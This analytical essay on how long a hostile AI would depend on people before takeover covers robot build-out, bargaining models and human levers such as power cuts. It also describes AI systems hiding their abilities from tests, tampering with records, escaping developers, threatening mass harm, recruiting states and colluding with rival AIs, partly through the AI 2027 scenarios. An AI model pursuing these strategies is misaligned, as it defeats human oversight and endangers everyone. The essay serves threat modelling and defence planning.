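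An AI would need much less to survive than to grow. Solar panels work for about thirty years and chips can last for decades, so a few robots could in principle keep some computers running on salvaged equipment after the grid failed. But the AI would be very weak, and in a real conflict people would still be around to unplug it.

### Why a better planner still has to wait

Some of the missing knowledge can come only from experiments. Hendrik Luuk, a scientist at Pfizer, argues that these set a minimum time however clever the planner is. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Luuk simulated agents that improve a technology by testing one idea after another. More intelligent agents choose better ideas, but each test takes just as long.

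An agent that always chose the most useful test ran about nine tests whether each took 1 unit of time, as it might on a computer, or 100 units, as it might in a laboratory. It needed 9.4 units in the first case and 902 in the second. If each test took three months, roughly the time a modern chip spends in production, nine in a row would take more than two years.

More intelligent agents waste fewer tests. In Luuk's model, an agent picks a productive idea with probability β + (1 − β)r, where β is its intelligence, from 0 to 1, and r is the share of available ideas that are productive. If r is 0.1, an agent with β = 0.1 succeeds 19 percent of the time and one with β = 0.9 succeeds 91 percent, so the better agent is 4.8 times as fast. The better agent is never more than nine times as fast (0.9 / 0.1), even when productive ideas are extremely rare.

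Luuk built much of this result into the simulation by fixing the length of a test and letting each agent run only one at a time. A real AI could run thousands in parallel or design one experiment that answers several questions. It still couldn't run tests in parallel when each depends on the result of the last, or learn in a week how a part wears over a year. These limits would seriously slow atomic-scale manufacturing, which nobody yet knows how to do, but would only slightly slow building more factories of a familiar kind. Luuk makes exceptions for attacks carried out entirely inside computers and for dangerous capabilities that already exist.

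### How execution could be short

Converting existing factories would save the most construction. Todd pointed out that the world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If converted car factories produced half as much by weight, they could make almost a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. Without conversion, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year. In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo guessed that with superintelligent AI in charge at every level, production could reach a billion a year within about one year.

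Weight is a poor measure of the work, though, since a humanoid has far more motors and joints than a car. A billion humanoids a year would need about 2,000 times as many reducers as the world can now supply, and another commenter estimated that their batteries would need ten times as much lithium as the world now produces. Binder tested a broader kind of conversion by letting his model scrap existing buildings and machines and reuse their parts. This brought forward the doubling of energy output by a few months at most, because most buildings and machines are either already in use or, like houses, not much help in making factories. A hostile AI would not have to protect living standards, so it could take more than Binder allowed, including the electricity that goes to homes, but the houses themselves would still be little help in making factories.

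An AI might avoid most of the construction by taking over machines that people have already built. Factories made 16 million drones in 2025, and the war in Ukraine showed that small workshops can scale up drone production without purpose-built plants. Today's machines would be of limited use to an AI, since most wheeled robots clean floors, most robotic arms are fixed in place, and drones need people to charge and arm them. In Shulman's scenario, though, people first build a large automated army for their own reasons. This work still takes years, but almost all of it is finished before anyone knows there is a conflict.

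People themselves are the other existing workforce. An AI that pays, deceives or threatens them could direct them through cameras and earpieces, much as in Davidson and Hadshar's stage of directed labour. Lee expects this to be technically possible at least a decade before robots can replace everyone, though he hopes people would refuse. Cotra thinks an AI might hold firm control of the world while it still depended on people for important physical tasks. Execution would then end well before independence was complete. (How much people could demand in return for their work is a separate question.)

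Causing damage requires the least industry. Luuk describes a case in which a catastrophic weapon already exists and an attacker only has to get past a narrow authorisation procedure to use it. An AI that did so could act within hours. Releasing a disease that someone else had developed would also take few machines. But as Cotra points out, an AI that killed the people who run the power stations would shut itself down too, unless it had already replaced them. An AI could therefore cause destruction quickly without gaining the control that would end the interval.

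### A plausible range

Five to ten years is a reasonable estimate for an AI that starts with today's machines and has to replace tens of millions of workers. Kokotajlo's one year, at the fast end, requires superintelligent management, cooperative governments and a solution to every shortage at once. Lee's fifty years, at the slow end, becomes more likely if robots keep breaking down or chipmaking knowledge proves hard to copy. An AI that can rely on human workers could finish much sooner. If people have already built it an army, it could take control in days or weeks.

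The number of useful machines at the start affects this range at least as much as how fast they multiply. Cutting the doubling time from twelve months to six months halves the wait. Starting with a million robots instead of 20,000 cuts it by more than half, and if robots become useful, companies and governments will build that first million themselves.

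## What gives humans leverage during the interval

An AI that needs five years to build enough robots will depend on people for most of that time. Workers will run its power stations and drive its lorries, and courts will enforce its contracts. These people could ask for something in return or refuse to continue. After the decision date, they could win better terms at most. But people cannot tell during a conflict whether that date has passed, so they have to use whatever leverage they have.

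### What the AI would lose without a deal

In Mohseni's bargaining model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI works at full efficiency only if people get at least a minimum share, enough to maintain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it uses. If they get less, its output falls to a fraction θ of what it would have been. θ measures the AI's independence. Without people's cooperation, an AI with θ = 0 produces nothing, and one with θ = 1 loses no output.

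People need a share x_h of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. They had all the resources then, but AI makes resources more productive, so a smaller share is enough. If the same land and energy yield 3.3 times as much for people as before, x_h is about 0.3.

People can also impose a loss γ on the AI if bargaining breaks down, measured as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full human cooperation. Without a deal, the AI ends up with θ − γ, while a deal that gives people a share x leaves it with 1 − x. An AI that cares nothing for people accepts the deal only if 1 − x is larger than θ − γ, so x must be smaller than 1 − θ + γ. People can therefore stay as well off as before only if x_h, the share they need for that, is below 1 − θ + γ.

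Suppose that x_h is 0.3 and the minimum that sustains human labour is 0.2.

| Independence (θ) | Cost people can impose (γ) | AI keeps without a deal | AI keeps if people get 0.3 | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Accepts |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Refuses |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Accepts |

When θ is 0.5, the AI gains from having people around. When θ is 0.9 and γ is 0.3, it would be better off if people did not exist, because it could then produce 0.9 alone. It still pays them because it would lose more by fighting.

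Even where the AI would accept a human share of 0.3, it may be able to insist on a smaller one. At θ = 0.5 and γ = 0, it prefers any human share from 0.2 to 0.5 to working alone. If it has all the bargaining power, it offers 0.2, as long as people would do even worse without a deal. By Mohseni's formula for human welfare, people would then have about 77 percent of what they had before AI. In 62 percent of the 16,384 combinations of values he tried, some deal left both sides better off than they would be without each other, but bargaining with an AI that cared nothing for people produced one in only 37 percent of the combinations. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities. In his illustration of rising capability, people become poorer than before AI when θ is only about a third, while the AI still needs them.

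Threats lose value as the AI grows. If people can destroy the same amount every year while the AI's potential output doubles annually, a γ of 0.3 falls to 0.15 after a year. At θ = 0.9, people need γ to be above 0.2, so their threat stops being enough after about seven months.

Growth also reduces the share of resources needed to support people. If resources became 100 times as productive in human hands, people would need only 0.01 of the total. An AI with θ = 0.98 would still gain by giving them that share in return for work, provided so little could sustain their labour. Mohseni accepts this but points out that people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far. At θ = 1 and γ = 0, the AI would not give up any share, however small.

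An AI that needs nobody might leave people alone. If it could get everything it wanted without touching what they have, they would lose nothing when talks failed. But it could make them poorer without attacking anyone, by outbidding them for land and energy.

### Who has something to withhold

An AI that needs electricity may be able to get it from any of several countries. Mohseni proves that if several identical groups can supply the same thing, each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the supply. Suppose electricity is worth 50 to the AI, and two neighbouring countries would each have 10 if they sold it none. If one asks for 40, the other can ask for 35, and the bidding continues until each would end up with only 10. If they negotiated together, they could hold out for much more.

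An AI could depend on ten million lorry drivers without any one of them having leverage over it. A small group that controls something irreplaceable has much more leverage. In one of Mohseni's examples, the 5 percent of the population that controls the computing supply chain stays above its pre-AI standard until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about it. For the other 95 percent to stay above theirs at θ = 0.5, the AI already has to put a weight of 0.81 on human welfare and 0.19 on its own goal. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that ordinary people bargain less well and lose more in a conflict. If they matched the small group in both respects, they would need no care from the AI at θ = 0.5.

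Competition among AIs can also help people. If several AIs bid for people's cooperation, they raise their offers until people receive its full value, 1 − θ. That value disappears as the AIs become independent of people, and copies of one model might bargain as a single party instead of competing.

### Halting and hiding

People can also threaten to halt the AI's growth, for example by stopping the construction of robot factories. The threat is useful because a side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, which is called the **commitment problem**. Suppose people now get 40 units and the AI gets 60. If construction continues, there will be 1,000 units to divide next year, but the AI will no longer need people and will offer them 10. People who foresee this will stop construction and keep their 40. Both sides would have preferred to continue construction and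 split the 1,000, with 100 for people and 900 for the AI.

Mohseni shows that such wasteful halts would not happen if the AI could bind itself in advance. An AI that cares somewhat about people can make them more common. In his example, they occur in 65 percent of the cases he tried when the AI puts no weight on human welfare and in 86 percent when it puts a weight of 0.8 on it. The partly caring AI gives people a better deal today, so they have more to lose by letting it grow. The halts disappear only when the weight passes about 0.995. He recommends building commitment devices while people can still halt, because the AI will have more say over the terms of any device built later.

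To halt an AI at the right moment, people have to know how capable it is, but their readiness to halt it gives it a reason to hide this. Suppose that being allowed to continue is worth 100 to the AI, and that tests catch 60 percent of the systems that pretend to be weak. Pretending then has an expected value of 40, so every capable AI will do it if the drawbacks are smaller than that. Even an AI that cares about people will pretend, since it also expects to be halted. People therefore learn little about an AI's ability from a weak test result, and an AI caught hiding its ability is not necessarily hostile.

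People let weak-looking AIs continue only while capable AIs are fairly rare. If letting a weak AI continue is worth 1 to them and letting a capable one continue is worth −4 on average, they will keep accepting weak-looking systems as long as fewer than about 38 percent are really capable. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

He also warns against using AIs to police other AIs. Suppose AIs that keep more resources multiply faster, and that well-behaved AIs leave people 30 percent of the resources they control while misbehaving ones leave nothing. Monitors catch 80 percent of the misbehaving AIs and take half of what they have. Misbehaving AIs then lose 40 percent on average, more than the 30 percent they save, so misbehaviour dies out. But if the monitors come from the same population, fewer of them do their job as misbehaviour spreads. Once more than a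 quarter of the population misbehaves, the average penalty falls below 30 percent and the misbehaving AIs take over.

### What the model leaves open

Mohseni proves under what conditions human leverage runs out, but he assumes that the world is moving towards them. He assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent and bargains better, while people can damage it less and conflict harms them more. Slow factories directly limit independence, which cannot rise faster than machines replace workers. If new tasks for people kept appearing, independence might never reach 1, its maximum. Mohseni's conditions would still be correct, but people would keep some leverage.

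His claim that people would eventually need a nearly perfectly aligned AI also assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that it values extra resources more and more as its abilities grow. When θ is 1, γ is 0 and x_h is 0.3, the weight on human welfare has to be at least 0.83 if the AI produces 10 units from all the resources, and at least 0.998 if it produces 1,000. In the runs where the AI had high independence, strong bargaining power and the ability to do people great harm, the typical weight required was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 without them.

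The choice of bargaining formula matters less. Mohseni tried two alternatives, and once the AI was mostly independent, the required weight was close to 0.97 under all three formulas. A more serious simplification is that most of the model's results treat humanity as one party. The model also leaves out delays. People in it know their leverage and can use it at once, whereas real governments may need months to find out that anything is wrong.

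### Responding in time

To use leverage, people have to detect a problem, attribute it to the right AI, agree on a response and carry it out. They must finish all four steps before the interval ends, or before the lever stops working if that happens sooner.

The 2026 breach of the Medicare portal took 97 days to become public. If governments then needed six months to agree on a response and three more to carry it out, the whole process would take about a year. Suppose that the AI's independence, θ, rises steadily from 0.1 to 1 during execution, that x_h is 0.3, and that people can hurt the AI only by withdrawing their cooperation. That cooperation stops being valuable enough when θ reaches 0.7, two-thirds of the way through execution.

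| Length of execution | Human cooperation is enough until | A 12-month response arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Month 40 | 28 months early |
| 2 years | Month 16 | 4 months early |
| 1 year | Month 8 | 4 months late |

Humans would have time for a slow response if construction took five to ten years, but not if it took only one. If the AI already had an army, they would have almost no time to respond.

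Agreeing on a response is probably the easiest step to shorten, because governments can do it beforehand. They could give a power company standing orders to disconnect a data centre under specified conditions. Those conditions should concern things that are hard to hide. An AI can pretend to be bad at chemistry, but it would have more trouble concealing a second robot factory or the electricity the factory uses.

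The means of responding must also survive the fast phase. A power station may be undamaged, but its operators may have no working telephone or may receive forged instructions to keep it running. Governments that have lost control of their computers might not be able to trust messages from one another, even if they all wanted to act. A hand-operated breaker, and a person with authority to open it, would survive such an attack better than an emergency system that needs approval from a distant ministry.

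### Four levers

Workers can withhold labour, companies can withhold materials, and governments can ban exports. This would work best where few people can do the job. The engineers at advanced chip factories and the makers of precision gears for robots have far more leverage than warehouse staff, whom an AI could replace with other people. A refusal by one gear maker would do little if its competitors took the order.

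Cutting off an AI's supplies harms it slowly. An AI that receives no new chips can keep using its old ones for years, so a chip embargo would limit its growth long before threatening its survival. A general strike by lorry drivers would leave people hungry before it shut down many data centres. Humans can lose this leverage if the AI has stockpiles, a second supplier or robots, or if it has learned the engineers' unwritten knowledge. Workers can't use it if they don't know they are working for a hostile AI. Mohseni mentions American horses and mules, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. Farmers had depended heavily on the animals, but the animals could not use that dependence to secure their future.

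Cutting the power works much faster. Grid operators, power station crews and governments control the electricity supply, and a small number of them can shut down a site within minutes. Suppose an AI with θ = 0.9 has its computers spread equally across ten countries, and its output is proportional to the number running. If two countries cut the power permanently, γ is 0.2, which is just too small when x_h is 0.3. Three countries would be enough, but each of the other seven could profit by continuing to host the AI, and it could pay them to stay out of the shutdown. A government that had no way to disconnect the data centres separately would also have to cut off the hospitals and water pumps on the same grid.

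Private power plants, large batteries and guards at the switchgear would remove the lever. So would moving enough computers to countries that refuse to cooperate. (People could still try to destroy the sites, which is a question of force.)

Courts, banks, share registries and regulators can cancel legal claims. They can freeze an account, void a purchase or suspend a company's directors, sometimes within days. But their power ends at the border, as the Nexperia dispute showed, and it doesn't extend to robots that obey whoever controls their software. An AI could also weaken that power by spending its money early or holding its property in a friendly country.

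The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs rights to make contracts and own property, so that they gain from repeated trade with people. This would also give people something to take away. Mohseni replies that the arrangement lasts only while the AI would lose more from lost trade and human retaliation than it would gain by breaking the rules. If people can no longer enforce the law, someone else must, perhaps another AI, and the outcome then depends on how much that enforcer cares about people.

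Governments and developers could offer an AI computing power, a share of future resources, or a promise not to delete it, in return for limits on what it builds. The offer is worth most while people can still halt construction. When θ is 0.9 and γ is 0.3, the AI would accept any human share below 0.4, which leaves room for a deal between 0.3 and 0.4. If γ then halves every year, that room disappears in seven months.

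An AI also has to believe that people will keep a deal, and it might reasonably doubt that the next government or other countries would. Oversight is an especially large concession to ask for. Mohseni finds that the better people are at correcting an AI, the more it has to care about them before it accepts correction. An AI that is hiding its control of the computers cannot reply to an offer without revealing itself. A public, standing offer might persuade it to come forward, but only if it thought people were fairly likely to discover it anyway.

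### The evening of 1 August 1914

All of these levers work only if the people carrying out a slow operation can be stopped. On 1 August 1914 the German emperor, Wilhelm II, tried to redirect such an operation and failed, even though he was supreme commander and humans were doing all the work.

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Its planners intended to send most of the army through neutral Belgium and Luxembourg, defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east against Russia, whose mobilisation they expected to be slow. The Open University's *What was the Schlieffen Plan* describes this as an attempt to replace a war on two fronts with two successive wars on one front. The army would travel by rail, and the military writer Peter Tsouras says in an article for HistoryNet that each of its 56 corps needed 280 trains, or about 15,700 in all.

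The Kaiser ordered mobilisation at five in the afternoon. Soon afterwards a telegram arrived from Prince Lichnowsky, the ambassador in London, reporting that Britain would keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack it. The delighted Kaiser told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, that the whole army would simply march east. According to Moltke's account that November in *Betrachtungen und Erinnerungen* (Reflections and Recollections), he told the Kaiser that this was impossible. The plan to deploy a million men had taken a full year's work, and nobody could improvise another. If the Kaiser insisted, he would have a disorderly crowd of armed men without food. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle, the field marshal who had beaten France in 1871, would have given him a different answer.

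Moltke eventually persuaded him to let the deployment run its course. Germany accepted the supposed British offer but said that, for technical reasons, its troops would still have to go to the French border. It promised not to cross that border before seven in the evening on 3 August, according to The Spectator's *General von Moltke's Memoirs* (1923). The Kaiser also ordered the army to respect the neutrality of Luxembourg, which a division was due to occupy the next day. Moltke went back to his office, wept and refused to sign any orders. At eleven that night the Kaiser summoned him again. A telegram from the British king had shown that there was no offer, and the Kaiser told him, "Now you can do what you like!" (DW's *Helmuth von Moltke* credits Moltke himself with reversing the order to halt the western mobilisation, but by Moltke's account the Kaiser gave way once he had read the telegram.)

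Some writers think Moltke was wrong about the railways. The history blog Weapons and Warfare quotes Barbara Tuchman, who argues in *The Guns of August* (1962) that the army could have changed the deployment because the General Staff had revised an alternative plan every year until 1913. General Hermann von Staab of the army's railway department was outraged when he learned after the war what Moltke had said. According to Tsouras, Staab published a book in 1925 to show that he could have moved four armies, a million men, to the east in ten days. Tsouras adds that the railway staff practised rerouting trains every year and that Moltke never asked Staab whether a change was possible.

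These objections are strong but not conclusive. Staab was defending his department's reputation eleven years later, with a plan that nobody had tried. The eastern plan was last revised in 1913, and by that autumn the General Staff had abandoned all the alternatives, according to The Open University. A year-old timetable might have been usable, or it might have produced the chaos Moltke feared. Moltke's testimony has problems too, because he wrote it after losing his command. He also claimed to have asked for the French fortresses of Verdun and Toul as a guarantee, but The Spectator traces that demand to the chancellor the day before.

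Moltke conceded that once the deployment was complete, he could send as many troops east as the Kaiser liked. He also thought it would be a catastrophe to march into Russia with a mobilised France behind him. His objection was partly strategic, although he presented it as a matter of logistics, and the Kaiser had no independent way to tell which it was. A government asking whether it could safely shut down an AI's factories would be in a similar position if the only people who understood the factories opposed the shutdown. If AI ran the factories, the government might have to ask the AI whether a shutdown was safe.

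Slow execution gave the Kaiser some control. His order covering Luxembourg and the promise to wait at the French border were both technically possible. But the plan required the army to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège at once, to get through the narrow gap south of the Netherlands. Christian Stachelbeck, in 1914-1918-online's *Moltke, Helmuth Johannes Ludwig von* (2016), writes that this raid put German operations under great time pressure and left no room for political solutions. Although planners expected the campaign to last months, there were only a few days in which to stop it without heavy losses.

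The railwaymen and reservists also had leverage in principle, since nothing could move without them. Moltke claimed the whole nation had united behind the war, while The Open University calls the shared enthusiasm a myth. Whichever is right, the deployment went ahead. Each man had orders and a place in the timetable, and anyone who refused would have been easy to replace.

The time condition might have been met that evening. The Kaiser had the news within hours and could give an order without anyone else's agreement. But the General Staff had discarded its alternative plan the year before, so he had no current plan for doing anything different. We don't know whether a different order would have worked, because the British offer turned out not to exist.

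## What the stronger side does while it waits

While an AI waits for its robots, it needs human workers to follow orders, as the men who kept Germany's trains running in August 1914 did. It also needs governments to leave its computers alone. Shulman described several ways to get both. The AI could hide until people have built the industry it needs, threaten so much harm that nobody dares to intervene, or offer technology to states that are behind.

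### Hiding until the factories are finished

Hiding is the cheapest strategy for an AI, because people pay for the chips, the electricity and the robots. Shulman told Patel that the AI does not even need people to build an army, because if it runs the civilian factories, it can use them for its own purposes later. He also thinks a country a year or two ahead of its rivals can put off building robot soldiers that might one day turn on it, but may take the risk once those rivals catch up.

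To hide for years, an AI has to control the software people use to check on it, and it has to keep its position. Developers replace their models often, and a successor might have different goals. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, the AI forecaster Eli Lifland says he thinks an AI with goals of its own would usually do better to stay with its developer than to escape. The leading companies control most of the advanced chips, so an escaped AI would fall behind the ones still inside, and the more it spread, the more likely someone would notice. An AI that stays can shape its successor and become a trusted adviser to its company, then to the government. He thinks escaping makes the most sense for an AI that cannot pass its goals on, because it loses its position either way.

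Evidence that never passes through the AI's computers could expose the AI. An electricity company might notice a factory using far more power than its declared output requires, or an inspector counting robots by hand might find more than the records show. The strategy fails if the AI is exposed while it still depends on people.

### The race ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), by Lifland, Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, is a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In the "race" ending, one of two, OpenBrain refuses to slow down because a Chinese company is close behind, and its AI hides until it no longer needs people.

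| Date in the scenario | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2027 | Researchers find signs that an AI called Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research |
| October 2027 | A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 advises senior officials, and people probably lose their last plausible chance of keeping control |
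| End of 2028 | Factories under AI direction make a million robots a month |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs create a joint successor |
| Mid-2030 | The joint successor kills nearly everyone |

In AI 2027, about two and a half years pass between the loss of control and the open takeover. In December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup, but it waits because people could still unplug it. High pay attracts workers who have lost their jobs to AI, and Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses as they build factories. The joint successor to Agent-5 and its Chinese rival waits even longer, because its chance of success rises as it gains power.

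Agent-4 doesn't hide well. Its developers catch it almost three years before the takeover, and a whistleblower gives their memo to the *New York Times*. But the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese company is only two months behind, so the committee carries on. The AI survives because people are unsure enough to put off a difficult decision.

In November 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, added a note explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year for AGI in its forecasts, while its median dates were somewhat later. In a 2026 update from the group, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. The scenario has a similar milestone in March 2027. If later events followed the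 mid-2028 date at the same intervals as in the scenario, people would lose control around spring 2029, and the open takeover would come in autumn 2031.

Lifland has also changed his mind about OpenBrain's clear lead. He told AXRP that the team chose a single leader because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they started writing in early 2024, but that he now thinks several companies are more likely to be close together. This change matters more than the dates, because an AI with several strong rivals has to hide from them too.

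### Threatening mass harm

An AI that people discover too early could try to hold them off. Shulman argues that if it had a weapon that could kill most people, governments would have to negotiate with it as they would with a nuclear power, rather than treat it as a criminal. Patel objects that a government should prefer even terrible losses to handing the AI everything. Shulman answers that the government's leaders would be choosing between near-certain death now and a promise of good treatment that the AI might keep.

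Suppose officials think the AI is 40 percent likely to carry out its threat if they destroy its servers, and 60 percent likely to kill them later if they leave it alone. If both outcomes are equally bad, they should attack now. If the AI persuades them that the second risk is only 30 percent, they should wait. The AI only has to make waiting look safer than attacking, which it can do without proving that it will spare them. It could also promise to spare countries that surrender, so that governments give in one after another instead of resisting together.

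For the threat to work, the AI needs a weapon that would survive an attack on its servers, and it has to convince governments that the weapon would survive without showing them how to disable it. It also has to seem willing to use the weapon. Shulman thinks mutual destruction might deter an AI less than it deters a state, because training constantly creates and deletes copies, so an AI may not mind losing most of them. But some copies would still need to survive, along with enough equipment to rebuild an industrial economy, which would be an enormous amount with today's technology. Until the AI has that equipment, carrying out the threat would shut the AI down too.

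Governments that knew the AI was bluffing could defy its threat, but they would have to be confident about stockpiles and robots they cannot see. Making the threat also exposes the AI to everyone at once and gives rival states a reason to cooperate. Shulman himself thinks the threat could hold off many of the countermeasures people might use, but would not be enough for a takeover.

### Offering technology to states that are behind

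An AI can also offer rewards. Suppose the United States and its allies lead in AI. An American AI that has escaped its developer's control could contact North Korea, Russia or China and ask for server farms and for workers to build robots. In return, it would supply technology that helps the country catch up. Some of the benefits would be immediate and easy to check, and the AI could point out that another government might accept if this one refuses.

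Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to help an AI build a robot army, though he conceded that the AI might pretend to be a human group, such as a criminal gang. Shulman replied that the AI would have good arguments. It would give up little by treating its helpers well, and it could combine that offer with threats against individual leaders. Patel then cited Lyndon Johnson as a precedent for the deception. Johnson spent decades persuading Southern segregationists that he was on their side, and as president he signed the laws that ended legal segregation.

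Steven Veld imagines such an offer in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). After the American government shuts Agent-4 down, surviving copies publish its weights and contact the leaders of several dozen countries. Agent-4 admits they have reason not to trust it fully, but argues they should trust the United States even less. It tells them Washington shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It concentrates on countries with no comparable AI of their own, because they have the most to lose by refusing.

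Shulman compared this strategy to the Spanish conquest of Mexico. He credited the analogy to an OpenAI employee, almost certainly Kokotajlo, who worked there at the time. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, too few to defeat the Aztec empire alone. But Spanish weapons won local battles, and peoples who resented Aztec rule joined the Spanish. When the capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521, the great majority of the attackers were local allies. Shulman added that Spain gradually subjugated these allies too.

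In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of them. The survivors retreated to the allied state of Tlaxcala, whose leaders argued over whether to turn against them. Tlaxcala could probably have changed who won at that point, but its leaders kept the alliance in return for promises that included a share of the spoils and freedom from tribute. Spain kept some of its promises, and Tlaxcala had privileges under Spanish rule that its neighbours lacked.

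The comparison is weaker evidence of what a clever minority can do by itself, because smallpox, which nobody had planned, arrived in 1520 and killed a large part of the population. Tlaxcala also could not have known what Spain would become, whereas a government that gets an offer from a runaway AI may have read warnings about exactly this. But Shulman thinks an AI might need fewer allies than Cortés. In the two Iraq wars, better-aimed weapons gave American forces an advantage in losses that he recalled as about 100 to 1. An AI could quickly improve an ally's targeting by a similar amount, which might soon make the ally too dangerous to attack.

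Satellite photographs of a new data centre, or unusual shipments of chips and machinery, could reveal such a deal before the ally becomes that strong. The host could also betray the AI. While the servers depend on its power stations, it can take the technology and then switch the servers off, or sell the AI's location to the leading powers. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* suggests that human allies could rent the servers and buy the land. The AI's headquarters would then be legal human property, and the authorities might struggle to tell what was happening there.

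### Settling with rival AIs

Other AIs may have the best chance of noticing what an AI is doing. If several AIs have their own goals, each could expose or attack the others. But a fight would do both sides some harm, and if they can predict who would win, they can agree on that result without fighting.

Suppose two such AIs expect to defeat people by working together, and everything at stake is worth 100. They agree that the stronger would win a fight between them 70 percent of the time, and that each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. A fight is then worth 60 to the stronger AI (70 − 10) and 20 to the weaker (30 − 10). Any division that gives the stronger AI between 60 and 80 leaves both better off than fighting would.

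The risk that people will notice a fight makes a settlement even more attractive. If an open fight carried a 30 percent chance that people would notice and shut down both AIs, fighting would be worth only 42 to the stronger AI and 14 to the weaker. A settlement could then give the stronger AI anything from 42 to 86. Shulman adds that when there are many factions, two that fight each other both lose ground to those that stay out.

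European powers did something similar in Africa. The LessWrong essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses the Scramble for Africa as an example of several technologically superior powers exploiting one continent. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory. No African state took part. The powers were bitter rivals but mostly divided the continent without going to war with one another.

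In *AI 2027*, people mistake such a settlement for peace. By early 2028 the Chinese AI has recognised what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same, and the two agree to support each other against humans. They still urge their governments to arm, which gives both of them more robots. In 2029 the AIs propose a treaty under which a joint successor, programmed to care about both countries, will replace them. The treaty is actually a compromise between the two AIs' own goals. International monitors watch the United States replace its chips.

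### When a settlement fails

Two AIs may disagree about who would win a fight. Suppose the weaker AI has secretly found a way into the stronger one's servers and now gives itself a 60 percent chance of winning. It expects 50 from a fight, while the stronger AI still expects 60, so no division of 100 can give both of them enough. If the weaker AI could prove its claim, the stronger one would lower its demands, but it would also learn which weakness to repair. AIs that hide their abilities from people, as Mohseni's model predicts they will, may therefore misjudge one another. A 30 percent chance of human intervention would still leave room for a deal, because it would reduce the stronger AI's expectation to 42 and the weaker AI's to 35. Only a large disagreement would lead them to fight in front of people who could stop both.

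A settlement can also fail because nobody can enforce it. The weaker AI may expect the stronger one to break its word after growing further, which is the commitment problem again. The joint successor in *AI 2027* is meant to solve this. Each side gradually replaces its own AI with one that both have designed and inspected. If either side breaks the agreement halfway through, the new AI in its data centres joins the other side against it.

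How well this works depends on how evenly matched the two are. If each has 100 units of computing power and one defects when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it fights with 70 units against 130. If the stronger AI starts with 300 units and the weaker with 100, the stronger still has the advantage at that stage, with 210 against 190. It loses the advantage only after a third of its hardware has changed over. Until then, the weaker AI has to trust it or ask it to go first. (These sums assume that strength depends only on hardware.)

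The method also requires the AIs to build a successor with exactly the goals they agreed on, which nobody can do today. Veld's AIs use a cruder method, mixing hundreds of thousands of copies of each AI throughout one company's systems so that neither can easily act alone. Lifland told AXRP that misaligned AIs at three different companies could probably cooperate, but that this was unclear because it would depend on how similar their goals were.

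### Whether the weaker AI would tell people

An AI that expects a poor settlement could warn humans instead. Suppose the settlement would give it 25 out of 100, and it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that people would believe it and stop the stronger AI in time. If they fail, it gets nothing. Warning them is better than settling only if they would then give it more than 62.5, and few governments would give that much to a system that had just admitted to plotting against them.

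If the settlement gave the weaker AI only 5, it would gain by telling people about the plot as long as they offered it more than 12.5. But the stronger AI could prevent that by offering it a little more. The weaker AI would then get a better deal because it had the option of telling, and people would never hear about the plot.

Buying silence becomes much harder when many AIs know the secret. If people promise 50 to the first system that comes forward, telling is worth 20 to each AI (40 percent of 50). The stronger AI must therefore give a rival 20 to keep it silent. With five rivals it would have to give away 100, leaving it nothing. Competition authorities use a similar method against companies that secretly fix prices, where the first to confess can usually escape the fine. The method works only if the informant trusts the promise and people can check what it tells them.

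Veld's scenario shows how difficult the checking could be. The American president orders Agent-4 and a rival company's AI, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is working against people. But Agent-4 has already tampered with its own records, and it draws attention to everything suspicious that Elara-3 has done. The human experts can conclude only that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president shuts it down. By then, Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. People who cannot judge the evidence themselves have to decide which AI to believe, and that difficulty seems real even though the story is invented.

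### Whether many systems could hide for years

Shulman also gives some of the best reasons to doubt that an AI could hide for so long. In 2023 he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at only one in four or one in five, partly because an AI plotting against its developers would be in an "astonishingly difficult" position. It would have to keep producing whatever people rated most highly, including convincing plans for putting down a robot rebellion. Its developers could ask it to describe a situation in which it would misbehave, then build that situation and see what it did. If it gave better answers by revealing more about itself, training would push it to reveal more, a problem human conspirators haven't faced.

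This is a strong argument for the period before the AI controls its own servers. Once it does, it can alter the tests and the training, and the pressure largely disappears. But several competing systems would still have several developers, each with its own records and staff. Suppose each system has a 5 percent chance per year of giving the secret away. Over the two and a half years in *AI 2027*, a single system has an 88 percent chance of staying hidden, but six systems have only a 46 percent chance of all staying hidden.

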